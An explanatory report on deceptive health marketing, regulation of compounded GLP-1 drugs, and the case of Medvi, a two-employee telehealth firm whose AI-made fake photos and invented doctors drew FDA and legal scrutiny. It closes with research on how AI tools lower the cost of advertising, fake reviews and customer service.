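# AI, small teams and deceptive marketing: can consumer protection regulators keep up?

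## What is a deceptive business, and who polices it?

Deceptive marketing is the use of claims or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. In the United States it is mostly a civil matter, and police are seldom involved. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the general federal ban on deceptive business practices, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and supplements. Both agencies send letters, negotiate settlements and sue. With AI tools, a handful of people can now do the advertising, customer service and programming that once took a large staff, whether or not their claims are true. Medvi, a telehealth company with two employees and $401 million in sales, connects customers online with clinicians who can prescribe. It drew attention to the worry that a small firm that misleads its customers might grow very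 large before any agency acts.

### The test for deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" but does not define deception. The working definition comes from the *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter the FTC (1983) sent to Congress. Under that definition, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

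Because a claim only has to be "likely to mislead", the FTC does not need to prove that anyone was actually deceived. It judges claims by how a reasonable consumer would understand them, so sellers are not liable for every foolish reading. A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but that does not make the name deceptive. The standard depends on the audience, so the FTC judges a cure marketed to the terminally ill by its effect on an ordinary terminally ill person. It also judges an advertisement as a whole. Fine print may not correct a false headline, and a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the buyer learns the truth later. Materiality is rarely disputed in health cases, because the FTC presumes that express claims and significant health and safety claims are material.

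The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, staff advice from 2022 that does not have the force of law, says that an advertisement's claims depend on what consumers understand from its text and pictures, regardless of the seller's intent. A weight-loss brochure showing doctors in white coats looking into microscopes probably implies clinical proof, whatever the text says.

Sellers must also have evidence for a factual claim, known as substantiation, before the advertisement runs. This is because an objective claim implies that the seller has grounds for it, so a seller without grounds misleads people even if the claim turns out to be true. For claims about health benefits, FTC staff generally expect randomised, controlled trials in humans. Customer stories are never enough, even if they are genuine, because a placebo effect could explain them.

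Xlear, a nasal spray maker that the FTC sued in 2021 over COVID-19 claims, asked a federal court in Utah to declare that this duty does not exist. According to LexBlog (2026), the company argued that Congress banned deceptive and unfair practices, not unsubstantiated claims. The court dismissed the suit as premature on July 27, 2026, according to the case note *challenge to FTC’s substantiation requirement isn’t yet ripe* (2026). The duty therefore stands, but the judge did not reject Xlear's argument.

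### One advertisement, written three ways

Suppose a registered company sells semaglutide online. Semaglutide (Ozempic, Wegovy) is a GLP-1 drug, one of a class of diabetes and weight-loss medicines with which people commonly group tirzepatide (Mounjaro, Zepbound). The company's version is a compounded drug: a pharmacy mixes it, and the FDA has not approved it as a finished product. The company writes:

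> *Meet the new you. The best decision you'll make all year. Compounded semaglutide, $250 a month with everything included, if a clinician decides it suits you. Not an FDA-approved product.*

If the price and the other facts are right, this is honest exaggeration. The FTC generally does not pursue puffery that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. But it refused to accept "electronic miracle" as puffery for a television antenna, because the seller's other gross exaggerations encouraged people to believe it.

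Now the same company, with the same drug, rewrites the copy:

> *Generic Wegovy, from only $79! Our patients lose 53 pounds on average.*

Suppose a company advertises a drug for $79, but that price buys only a membership and the drug costs extra. Nobody has run a study to support the ad's claims, and the before-and-after photographs show people who were never customers. This is legal-adjacent fraud, meaning deception by a registered business whose product or service may be lawful to sell. Civil regulators, not police, usually handle it. Foley & Lardner's *Health Care Marketing Enforcement* describes a similar case against the telehealth company NextMed, which settled. The FTC alleged that NextMed advertised "only $79 for your first month" without disclosing the cost of medication, claimed an unsubstantiated average weight loss of 53 pounds and used fake before-and-after photographs. In September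 2025 the FDA warned more than 50 compounders and manufacturers about misleading claims, including that compounded products were "generic" versions of the approved drugs, according to Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Sends Warning Letters to More Than 50 GLP-1 Compounders and Manufacturers* (2025).

A last version:

> *Real Wegovy, $99. No prescription needed. Ships today.*

Criminal fraud is a knowing scheme to take money by lying. For example, a seller might plan to ship nothing, or to ship a vial of salt water instead of the advertised product. To convict, a prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the seller knew they were lying.

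The line between civil deception and criminal fraud is less clear in real cases. A manager who knowingly invents the 53-pound figure could in principle face a fraud charge as well as a civil case. Such cases probably tend to stay civil because it is hard to prove what the manager knew, and because customers did get a prescription and a drug that may have worked. "Fraud" is also an imprecise word here, because many civil cases end without a court deciding whether the company deceived its customers. They end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts binding terms, usually without admitting wrongdoing.

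### Who does what

The FTC covers advertising and billing. Its main tool on billing is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which governs subscriptions that renew unless the customer cancels. Sellers must disclose the material terms before taking card details, get express consent and offer a simple way to stop the charges. A separate FTC rule bans fake reviews, including AI-generated ones. On March 20, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas, held in *Intuit v. FTC* that the agency must bring deceptive-advertising claims in federal court, not before its in-house judges. Debevoise's *FTC Developments Impacting Healthcare Enforcement and False Advertising Challenges* (2026) expected the ruling to push more cases into the courts, though its reach beyond that circuit was unsettled.

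The FDA approves drugs and has primary responsibility for labelling, while the FTC takes the lead on advertising under an agreement between the two agencies. Supplements are regulated more lightly and do not need approval before sale. The distinction between labelling and advertising largely disappears for compounded drugs, because the federal drug statute treats a compounded drug as misbranded if its advertising or promotion is false or misleading. A telehealth company's home page can therefore fall under both agencies' authority.

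State attorneys general enforce their own states' consumer protection laws, many of which resemble the FTC Act. Medical and pharmacy boards license clinicians and pharmacies and can discipline them for bad practice. State boards also pass along federal rules, as the Washington State Board of Nursing did with the FDA's compounding limits. But the boards' authority is mostly limited to licence holders, and a company that only does marketing may not hold a licence. Foley & Lardner note that membership models can also raise issues under the federal ban on kickbacks and state rules against clinicians splitting fees with unlicensed businesses. Federal and state prosecutors bring the criminal cases.

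### Compounding and the shortage

Compounding is an old and useful part of pharmacy. *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026), a notice from HHS, the FDA's parent department, describes it as combining, mixing or altering ingredients to suit an individual patient. Pharmacy Times (2026) reports that GLP-1 drugs can still be compounded, as exceptions, for patients who are allergic to an inactive ingredient or need a strength that no manufacturer sells. Ordinary pharmacies work under section 503A of the drug statute and fill prescriptions for named patients. Outsourcing facilities work under section 503B and can make larger quantities for clinics and hospitals. The FDA does not check either kind of product for safety, effectiveness or quality before sale. That does not make a compounded drug unsafe, as the pharmacist Scott Gavura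 points out in Science-Based Medicine, but the patient must rely on the standards of whoever mixed it.

The law restricts both kinds of compounder from copying drugs already on the market. A pharmacy may not make what is essentially a copy "regularly or in inordinate amounts", and an outsourcing facility generally may not make one at all. A drug shortage suspends much of this restriction. Semaglutide and tirzepatide ran short in 2022 as demand soared, and while they stayed on the FDA's shortage list, compounders could copy them on a large scale. Telehealth companies supplied the customers, and the business could work without misleading anyone.

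Then the supply recovered. The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in October 2024, reconsidered during a lawsuit, and confirmed its decision on December 19, 2024. It declared the semaglutide shortage over on February 21, 2025. According to the FDA's running notice for compounders (2026), pharmacies got 60 days to stop making copies and outsourcing facilities got 90. Litigation in Texas extended some of those deadlines, and the last grace period ended on May 22, 2025.

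The main route that remained was the exception for individual patients. If a prescriber documents that a change to the drug makes a significant difference for a particular patient, a pharmacy may compound the changed version. In April 2026 the FDA cautioned that adding vitamin B12 to semaglutide does not necessarily exempt a seller from the copying ban. It also said it does not intend to act against a pharmacy that fills four or fewer prescriptions for a given copy in a month. The same month, the FDA (2026) proposed keeping semaglutide and tirzepatide off the list of bulk ingredients that outsourcing facilities may use.

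Compounded GLP-1 drugs are sold on a much larger scale than four prescriptions a month. Gallup's *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (2026) surveyed 5,065 adults in May and June 2026, a year after the last grace period, and found 11% taking these drugs for weight loss. Of current users, 18% were on a compounded version, or roughly one American adult in fifty, and another 13% did not know whether theirs was a brand-name product. In September the FDA warned a major compounding pharmacy that it was copying weight-loss drugs in "inordinate amounts", as reported in CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?* Defenders of the trade argue that it lowers prices, widens access and helps patients who need an individual formula, while critics doubt the products' safety and efficacy. Pifer Parduhn's *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’* (2026) found the two sides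 still disagreeing in November. A customer cannot tell from an advertisement whether a compounded GLP-1 drug is lawful to sell, because that depends on who mixed it, for whom and why.

### From the advertisement to the vial

Semuels (2026), in *Compounding Pharmacies for Weight-Loss Drugs Are Booming. Should You Trust Them?*, describes Diane Kinkade, a 72-year-old who wanted a GLP-1 drug but whose doctor declined to prescribe one. She found a telehealth site that was willing to after a brief questionnaire. Its partner pharmacy sent her compounded tirzepatide for $250 a month, compared with $399 from the manufacturer's own online service. The website and the pharmacy are different businesses, and often more than two are involved.

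Suppose a customer sees a video promoting a telehealth company, in which a woman describes a 53-pound weight loss. The video was made by an affiliate marketer, an outside advertiser who earns a commission for each customer or lead sent to a seller. The link under the video carries a code that identifies whom the seller must pay when the customer buys. The affiliate earns more when more people click and buy, which rewards bold claims. The seller may never have watched the video, but that is not much of a defence. FTC staff hold that everyone who takes part directly in the marketing, or has authority to control it, must check that the claims are truthful and supported. An accurate checkout page does not necessarily cure a deceptive video either, given the FTC's view of deceptive first contacts.

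The link opens the telehealth company's site, where the customer answers some health questions and enters a card number. The company may own little more than the brand, the site and the customer list. The rest, such as clinicians, pharmacies, shipping or software, comes from a white-label provider, a firm whose services other companies sell under their own brands. A clinician in the provider's network reads the answers and writes a prescription. A pharmacy, possibly in another state, mixes the drug and posts it. The vial arrives with the telehealth company's logo on it, and the company bills the card again the next month.

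That logo can be a legal problem in itself. According to Venable's *FDA’s Latest GLP 1 Crackdown* (2026), the FDA announced 30 warning letters to telehealth companies over compounded GLP-1 drugs on March 3, 2026, objecting among other things to branding that obscured the real compounder. A warning letter tells a firm that it appears to be breaking the law; it carries no fine and is not a court finding. In a later letter, *OrderlyMeds LLC dba OrderlyMeds* (2026), the FDA objected that the company's logo on pictured labels falsely suggested that OrderlyMeds made the drugs. It also objected to the phrase "FDA-licensed pharmacy", since no such licence exists. The FDA suggested that the company, among other steps, name the actual producer in its reply.

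Every agency could act on some part of the hypothetical sale. The FTC could pursue the video and the monthly charge, and the FDA the drug claims and the vial. The customer's attorney general could sue under state law. One board could examine the clinician's prescribing and another the pharmacy, and a prosecutor could bring charges with proof of a knowing lie. With this overlap, one agency might catch what the others miss, but no federal law puts any of them in charge of the whole transaction, and most can remove only a part of it. If a board suspends the clinician, the white-label provider can assign another, and if the seller drops the affiliate, the same video can send customers to a different brand. The FTC set up a Healthcare Task Force in March 2026 to coordinate this kind of work. According to Debevoise, it brings together the FTC's own bureaus and offices.

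## How did Medvi reach $401 million in sales with two employees?

Medvi works much like the company in the hypothetical sale, with other firms doing the medical work. Matthew Gallagher, a self-taught programmer, launched it from his house in Los Angeles in September 2024. Its best-known figures come from a New York Times profile of April 2, 2026, quoted at length in Techdirt's scathing commentary *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam*. According to the profile, Gallagher set up Medvi in two months with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools. The company signed up 300 customers in its first month and another 1,000 in its second. In 2025, its first full year, it had $401 million in sales. Gallagher's only employee is his younger brother Elliot, whom he hired in April 2025.

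The blog Virtual Uncle puts Medvi's 2025 profit at $65 million, or 16.2% of sales. It compares the company with Hims & Hers, a publicly traded telehealth company with 2,442 employees, $2.4 billion in revenue and a 5.5% margin. Sales per employee were about $200 million at Medvi and $1 million at Hims & Hers, but this is a poor measure of efficiency. Medvi spent roughly $336 million in 2025, and two people's pay can't account for much of that. Most of it must have gone to suppliers, advertising and other outside costs.

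The Times said it had access to Medvi's financial records to verify its revenue and profits, but this was not an audit, and some readers were unconvinced. *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026), an article in the trade publication Drug Discovery and Development, mentions a search-traffic professional who thought Medvi's website had far too few visitors for such sales. Still, the figure is plausible. Medvi reported 250,000 customers by the end of 2025, which implies sales of about $1,600 per customer, not unusual for a drug subscription. A former marketing partner also says in court filings that its work brought Medvi tens of millions of dollars a month.

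The $1.8 billion in the Times's headline claim is a projection of 2026 sales, and it is much less certain than the $401 million for 2025. Techdirt points out that it was extrapolated from sales in early 2026. To reach it, Medvi would have to average $150 million in sales a month, compared with about $33 million in 2025. The figure is also not a valuation of the company, which has no outside investors and no official valuation. It drew attention because Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had predicted in 2024 that AI would make a one-person billion-dollar company possible, and the Times presented Medvi as very nearly that.

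The Times profile did not mention an FDA warning letter from six weeks earlier, a class action over spam email, a lawsuit alleging that a product sold through Medvi doesn't work, or the apparently invented doctors in Medvi's advertisements. About thirty paragraphs in, it reported that Medvi had used AI-generated models and altered before-and-after photographs, but called these "shortcuts" that Gallagher had since fixed. A reader of the profile could easily conclude that AI alone explained Medvi's sales, though none of this makes the sales figures wrong.

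### What "two employees" leaves out

Gallagher's AI tools did work that would normally need programmers, designers, copywriters and a call centre. He used the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, Midjourney for images, Runway for video and ElevenLabs for synthetic voices. According to eWeek's *Man Turns $20K and AI Tools Into a $1.8B Telehealth Business*, AI wrote the code and website copy, made the advertisements, handled customer service and analysed the company's performance. Telecare Aware's *NY Times’ highly questionable but glowing–and viral–portrait* adds that AI agents connected the various systems. This is largely Gallagher's own account, and it is unclear from this how much the tools did without help. The Times also mentioned contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies, so people did some of the technical and marketing work.

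Gallagher outsourced the medical side to two white-label providers, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health. They handled doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance, Buntz reports. According to Medvi's website, OpenLoop's clinicians decide whether to prescribe. OpenLoop is itself a large operation. A hacker who broke into its systems in January 2026 claimed to have taken the records of about 1.6 million patients.

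OpenLoop also helps its partners sell. *The MEDVi Files* (Keeler, 2026), a review of the court filings, describes an OpenLoop guide that gives prospective partners suggested page layouts and step-by-step marketing strategies. The same package includes prescribing, pharmacy fulfilment and payment routing, so a founder could outsource most of a telehealth company without using a chatbot.

Gallagher told Business Insider that "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising went through affiliate marketers. One was The Offer, a Canadian company that signed a contract with Medvi in September 2024, the month of the launch. Medvi agreed to pay it for each customer who bought, and to keep tracking code and special landing pages on its sites so that The Offer could count those customers. In its lawsuit over unpaid commissions, The Offer says the arrangement brought Medvi "tens of millions of dollars" in revenue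 a month. Even $20 million a month would be more than half of Medvi's average monthly sales in 2025. The Offer has reason to stress its importance, and the phrase may describe only the best months. But if the claim is even roughly right, outside marketers were central to Medvi's growth from the beginning.

The count of two employees includes only the people on Medvi's payroll. Clinicians, pharmacists, engineers, account managers, media buyers and affiliates also worked on its sales, and many of them presumably served other brands too. It is unclear how many full-time jobs their work for Medvi adds up to.

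The most likely reason Medvi in particular grew so large is the amount and reach of its advertising, in a market where many people wanted GLP-1 drugs and could not afford the branded versions. Its AI tools and suppliers can't fully explain its size, because anyone could buy the same tools, and a lawsuit against OpenLoop lists a dozen other storefronts on the same network. Keeler thinks the court filings, taken together, make Medvi look like the biggest of them. The published evidence doesn't show how many of Medvi's customers would have bought from it if all of its advertising had been honest.

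The drug shortage helped Medvi at first, but by its own counts most of its customers came later. In May 2025, when the last grace period for copies ended, Medvi claimed on its website to have more than 50,000 patients. If both that number and the year-end figure of 250,000 are right, about four in five customers joined after the general permission to copy had expired. Around that time, many sellers moved to "personalised" formulas and argued that these were not copies.

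### Borrowed photographs and invented doctors

The technology news site Futurism investigated Medvi's marketing in May 2025, when the company was about eight months old. Medvi's website showed before-and-after photos of three customers and said the photos and results came "from MEDVi patients". One of them, "Michael P", had supposedly lost 48 pounds in five months. Harrison Dupré's *This Sleazy GLP-1 Prescription Site Is Using Deepfaked “Before-and-After” Photos* reports that the same body appeared in a 2018 Daily Mail article about people who had stopped drinking. Someone had replaced the man's face, apparently with AI. His original Reddit post dated his weight loss to 2016 and 2017, before semaglutide was approved for weight loss. The pictures of "Sandra K" came from a 2021 Newsweek article, and those of "Melissa C" had been online for almost a decade.

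The face swapping is the best-supported finding about Medvi's marketing, because the originals are public and Gallagher later acknowledged the swaps to the Times. The site also displayed the logos of the Times, Bloomberg and other outlets, as if they had covered the company. The Times said Medvi had merely advertised in the Times and Bloomberg.

There is less evidence about Medvi's listed doctors. Harrison Dupré confirmed that they were real people and wrote to each of them. Only Tzvi Doron, an osteopathic practitioner, had replied by the time of publication. He said he had nothing to do with Medvi and wanted his name off the site. The others' silence doesn't show whether they were involved with Medvi. The same doctors appeared on another GLP-1 website, NuHuman, and in April 2026 Buntz found a third site that used some of the names Medvi listed at the time, but with different faces. The sites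 may have copied their lists from a common source, which would explain the overlap but wouldn't make Doron a partner of Medvi.

According to the Times, after hiring his brother, Gallagher used the extra time to replace the altered photographs with pictures of real customers. Harrison Dupré, in *Why Is the New York Times Laundering the Reputation of a Sleazy AI Startup*, checked this against archived copies of Medvi's main site, medvi.org. The fake transformations disappeared from the homepage a few days after the first Futurism article. But in March 2026 the site again showed a Melissa C, a Sandra K and a Michael P, now pictured as entirely different people. The new Sandra's fingers melted into her phone. Visual glitches are weak proof that a photo is fake, but it is hard to see how real customers could have the same three names as the invented ones.

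Many of the doctors in Medvi's social media ads don't seem to exist. On April 3, 2026, Buntz searched for "medvi" in the Ad Library, Meta's public database of ads on its platforms, and got more than 5,000 active results. Many ran under the names of apparently invented physicians, including a "Professor Albust Dongledore" and a "Dr. Richard Hörzgock". The Facebook page of a "Dr. Robert Whitworth", which promoted Medvi's erectile dysfunction drug, gave a Montana street address that does not appear to exist. Several of the supposed doctors used identical scripts.

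According to Buntz, Business Insider examined the same database and traced some of the profiles. "Dr. Matthew Anderson MD" had an Angolan phone number and a page previously associated with a gospel musician. "Dr. Spencer Langford MD" was traced to a clothing store in the Republic of Congo. Other profiles had garbled text or the watermark of Gemini, Google's AI model. After Business Insider raised this with Gallagher, the number of active ads fell from over 5,000 to about 2,800.

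Those totals come from a keyword search that finds any advertisement mentioning Medvi, whoever paid for it, so they don't show how many Medvi ran itself. The reviews say "many" used invented doctors but don't give a share. Affiliates were behind many of the profiles Business Insider looked at. Still, the drop of nearly half suggests that Medvi, its affiliates or Meta could remove a large number of these advertisements within days once a journalist asked.

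Medvi warned in small print at the bottom of its website that people in its advertisements "may be actors or AI portraying doctors and are not licensed medical professionals". Someone who saw "Dr. Langford" on Facebook would have had to click through to the website and scroll to the bottom to read this.

### The FDA letter and Gallagher's reply

The FDA sent Medvi a warning letter dated February 20, 2026, one of 30 that the agency announced on March 3. Close Concerns' *FDA issues 30 warning letters to telehealth companies* (2026) lists Medvi among the recipients. The FDA had two main objections. Pictures of vials and pill bottles bearing Medvi's name suggested that Medvi made the drugs, which it did not. And phrases such as "Same active ingredient as Wegovy® and Ozempic®" falsely implied that the FDA had approved or evaluated the compounded products. The agency said its list was "not intended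 to be an all-inclusive statement of violations" and warned that it could seize products or seek an injunction.

Gallagher responded in a statement on April 8 that the website in the letter, medvi.io, belonged to an affiliate marketing agency and contained outdated copy. He said Medvi's real address was medvi.org. He also said that Medvi had made the affiliate remove the material, and that he understood the affiliate had replied to the FDA. "My company MEDVi has never received a letter from the FDA," he said.

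Part of this may be true. The claims quoted in the letter do come from medvi.io, affiliates often build sites around a seller's brand, and the FDA may have written to the company whose name it saw there. But the FDA addressed the letter to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi" ("doing business as"), at a suite in Newark, Delaware, and included one of Medvi's email addresses. A promotional Santelog article that cites Medvi's website gives the same company name and suite, so the FDA sent the letter to the company's own published address, even if nobody at Medvi received it.

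The history of the two websites also counts against Gallagher's account. Harrison Dupré reports in *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients* that in May 2025 medvi.io carried no affiliate disclaimer and told visitors to write to an address at medvi.org. More important, when the FDA recorded the violations on medvi.io in December 2025, the medvi.org homepage showed the same Medvi-branded bottles, which appear to have been removed only after the FDA's letter. So even if an affiliate ran medvi.io, one of the FDA's two objections applied equally to the site Medvi says is its own. Harrison Dupré asked who the affiliate was and when it took over medvi.io, but got no answer. Documents establishing both would do much to settle whether Gallagher's account is accurate.

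Gallagher blamed affiliates for the invented doctors too. He told Business Insider that Medvi's policy was to disclose when a doctor was played by an actor or generated by AI, or not to use such portrayals at all, and that it worked to take down affiliate ads that broke this rule. In his April 8 statement, he said he had "recently become aware" of what might be AI-generated practitioners and that Medvi now prohibited such advertising. That statement is hard to reconcile with the small print on Medvi's own website, which Buntz had quoted four days earlier. On April 3, Gallagher had publicly compared the doctor pictures to stock photography. The comparison fails when a picture comes with a name, an "MD" and a recommendation, because a customer may reasonably take those as a real doctor's endorsement.

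Gallagher's defence of the business itself is more substantial. Licensed clinicians write the prescriptions and pharmacies mix the drugs, though he complained that half of X thought he was "slinging fake Ozempic out of my garage with a robot doctor". He argues that white-label telemedicine lets people get care from home and has pushed drug companies to lower their prices. Many people did get GLP-1 drugs more cheaply from compounders. But that argument only supports selling compounded drugs online, which a company can do without inventing doctors or altering photographs.

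### The lawsuits

Private plaintiffs and a former partner have also gone to court. Keeler describes five cases, which stood as follows in early April 2026:

| Case | Medvi's role | What it concerns | State in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Siuksta v. MEDVi* (federal court, Florida, May 2025) | Defendant | Unsolicited text messages | Medvi did not respond; the plaintiff withdrew the case and may refile |
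| *Starling v. MEDVi* (federal court, California, late 2025) | Defendant | Unsolicited text messages | Medvi denies sending unlawful texts |
| *Day v. OpenLoop Health* (federal court, Delaware, November 2025) | Not a defendant | Tirzepatide tablets that allegedly do not work | OpenLoop has asked the court to dismiss the case |
| *The Offer v. MEDVi* (California state court, December 2025) | Defendant | Unpaid affiliate commissions | The judge has let The Offer secure assets for the debt |
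| *James v. Medvi* (federal court, California, March 2026) | Defendant | Spam email from affiliates | Newly filed |

None of these cases had produced a ruling on whether Medvi deceived its customers. The only court order against the company concerned unpaid bills. The Offer had sent Medvi two invoices in September 2025, for $845,205 and $216,330, shortly after a competitor of Medvi bought The Offer's business. Medvi paid neither. Gallagher told the court in a sworn declaration that the company "has the funds to pay the due balance but chooses not to". In early March 2026 the judge granted attachment orders against both Medvi and Gallagher, who had personally guaranteed the debt.

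*James* could cost far more. The plaintiff alleges that Medvi pays affiliates who send mass emails with false sender details and misleading subject lines, in breach of California's anti-spam law. One email gave its postal address as "123 Wellness Blvd, Healthtown, USA" and led to a Medvi page with tracking codes in the link. The suit seeks $1,000 for each unlawful email, on behalf of at least 100,000 people. If each person received one such email, the total would be at least $100 million, more than Medvi's reported profit for 2025. The plaintiff in another case, *Wilson v. Medvidi*, seems to have sued the wrong company. The defendant sells treatment for attention deficit disorder, but Keeler found that links in the plaintiff's text messages led to medvi.org.

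*Day* concerns the product itself. The plaintiff, from North Carolina, bought compounded tirzepatide tablets through Medvi and is suing OpenLoop and a compounding pharmacy, Triad Rx. The claims include fraud and breaches of the federal racketeering statute, which lets private parties sue over an alleged pattern of crimes. According to the complaint, tirzepatide is a large molecule that digestive enzymes break down before it can reach the blood, so a plain tablet should do nothing. Rybelsus, an approved tablet form of semaglutide, needs an absorption enhancer to get roughly 1% of the drug into the body. If the allegation is right, the customer paid for a medicine with no effect, which is worse than an exaggerated advertisement for a working drug. In April 2026 a page on medvi.org still showed a Medvi-branded bottle of the tablets.

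Medvi is not named as a defendant, which is odd because the complaint discusses it at much greater length than any other storefront. Keeler calls the absence conspicuous. OpenLoop argues in its defence that it only provides infrastructure, that independent clinicians make the medical decisions, and that websites such as Medvi's control what customers are told. Medvi blames its affiliates for the worst of the marketing. A customer who felt cheated would have to work out which business made the false claim and which had the power to stop it.

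Medvi removed two of its listed physicians from its website on April 10, after Buntz had asked them for comment. Affiliates kept promoting the company. *MEDVi QUAD ED Reviews 2026* (2026), a paid article of June 29, is written as a guide for careful buyers of Medvi's erectile dysfunction drug and discloses that its links may earn a commission. The FTC, meanwhile, sued a much larger company, Hims & Hers, which disputes the allegations. As of September, that was the agency's latest lawsuit against a telehealth business, according to *Telehealth companies keep exposing their customers' medical data. What should they do?* (Perrone, 2026).

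## Which jobs in a deceptive business can AI do, and what does that save?

Gallagher split the work at Medvi between AI tools and outside suppliers, and most companies that sell health products online could do much the same. A deceptive company makes up some of its material, but it has nearly the same jobs to do as an honest one, because it also has to attract customers, take their money and answer their emails.

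| Job | What AI tools can do in late 2026 | What still needs people, licences or cash |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing advertisements | Draft any number of versions and revise the ones that do well | Money for advertising space, and enough viewers to tell the versions apart |
| Images and video | Make photographs, voices and presenters | Someone to pick the good ones; real customers, if the pictures are to be true |
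| Endorsers and reviews | Invent names, faces, scripts and opinions | Accounts to post from, and a purchase where the site verifies reviewers |
| Website | Write the code and the copy | A bank account and a payment processor |
| Answering customers | Handle routine chats and calls | Clinicians for medical questions, staff for unusual cases |
| Refunds and complaints | Sort requests, draft replies, contest disputed charges | Cash for the refunds |
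| Compliance | Compare copy with published rules, draft policies | Evidence for the claims, and a person who answers for them |
| Prescribing and dispensing | Prepare questionnaires and summaries | Licensed clinicians and pharmacies |

AI saves the most where the product is words or pictures and nobody needs a licence to make them. Some good experiments now measure how much it saves and whether its output sells. But the advertising experiments tested ordinary marketing, so they are only indirect evidence about deception.

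### Writing and testing advertisements

A new version of an advertisement now costs almost nothing. Meta offers advertisers a tool that takes one text and suggests several variations, which *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. On one large online retail platform, one or two employees used to spend several hours a month writing a few dozen promotional phone notifications. In an experiment there in December 2023, AI produced nearly 2.7 million versions, as Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*. The platform gained volume, but it must have saved very little in wages because the job had taken so few hours.

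The evidence that AI advertisements are also more persuasive is decent but mixed. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) ran two studies comparing AI-made and human-made advertisements. In the first, 400 people saw advertisements tailored to personality traits and preferred the AI's 51.1% of the time, which is effectively a tie. In the second, 800 people judged advertisements that used general persuasion techniques and preferred the AI's 59.1% of the time. The AI did best with appeals to authority (63.0%) and to what other people do (62.5%), which are the appeals that deceptive marketers make with fake doctors and fake customers. But participants stated a preference without spending their own money, and recognising an advertisement as AI-made reduced its appeal by 21.2 percentage points.

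In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The teams made 11,024 advertisements. Those with an AI agent produced 50% more per worker and wrote better text, while the all-human teams made better images. When Ju and Aral ran the advertisements on X, with about five million impressions, the two kinds of team did about equally well overall. A 50% gain would let four people do the work of six, which is useful but not nearly enough to reduce a company to two people. The AI agent made its images with DALL-E 3, which is now an old model, so the gap in image quality has probably narrowed.

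The largest effect comes from combining AI writing with live testing. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), a model started from human-written advertisements, proposed variants and refined them using results from past campaigns. The experimenters then tested 50 versions on real traffic. AI had refined all of the top six, and the best of these got 45.1% more engagement than the best human-written version. Picking the winner from so many versions somewhat overstates its advantage, and more engagement may not mean more sales. A new company would also lack the past campaign data, although an experienced affiliate marketer might have plenty.

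This kind of testing saves more labour for a deceptive seller than for a careful one. A careful seller needs someone to read the versions and find the claims that need evidence, and a team of two can't read thousands. Choosing ads by clicks doesn't check whether their claims are true. If one version promises a 53-pound weight loss and another says "if a clinician decides it suits you", the false one will probably get more clicks. A founder could end up running it without having decided to lie, but that wouldn't be a defence.

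AI writing doesn't always help. Fang and colleagues also tested Google advertisement titles written by an AI model with no special training for advertising. Across 1.2 million products, the titles had no detectable effect on sales.

### Reviews and endorsers

Fake reviews are the clearest case of AI doing a deceptive job well. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had ChatGPT write another 25, prompting it to include the occasional typo and vary the length. They then asked 300 British adults to tell the real reviews from the fake ones. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance, and AI models did no better. People were more suspicious of glowing reviews and more easily fooled by fake negative ones.

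This applies quite directly to legal-adjacent fraud, since a registered company selling a lawful product is the kind of business that might want fake reviews. But it only shows that fakes can pass unnoticed, not how many sellers use them or how much they earn from them.

Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for signs of AI writing in 13.8 million reviews posted on Trustpilot in 2023 and 2024. They compared reviews before and after OpenAI cut prices or released new models. Trustpilot marks some reviews as verified because they come from a confirmed transaction, and these are harder to fake. If AI was writing reviews, a release should therefore change only the unverified ones. In the week after a release, unverified reviews became more negative than verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. The effect came from new models rather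 than price cuts.

Lerman and colleagues suspect that companies were attacking their rivals more than praising themselves. Another explanation they give is that Trustpilot's filters may catch fake praise more often than fake complaints. The effects were modest, and the method can't identify any particular review as fake. Even so, the study is the best evidence here that cheaper and better AI changes what sellers do outside a laboratory.

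Inventing a doctor takes little more work than inventing a review, as the advertisements for Medvi showed. The account used to post the content may cost more than the content itself. People who had worked in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told researchers that identity documents used to set up a social media profile often cost $70 to $100.

### Customers, refunds and compliance

A company that relies on people for customer service has to hire and train more of them as orders come in, so using AI makes it easier to grow. OpenAI (2026) reports that AI agents at Cars24, an Indian used-car company, handle more than a million minutes of conversation a month, which is over 16,000 hours, or more than 100 people talking full-time. This is a success story published by the vendor, so it is better evidence of the volume of conversations than of their quality.

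Fang and colleagues report a two-month experiment in 2023 in which about 44,600 shoppers with questions before buying got either an AI chatbot or an automatic message that no service was available. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%. The experiment didn't compare it with a human agent, so the result is better evidence of the effect of having service than of replacing staff. That is still relevant to a small company, where the realistic alternative to a chatbot is often no service.

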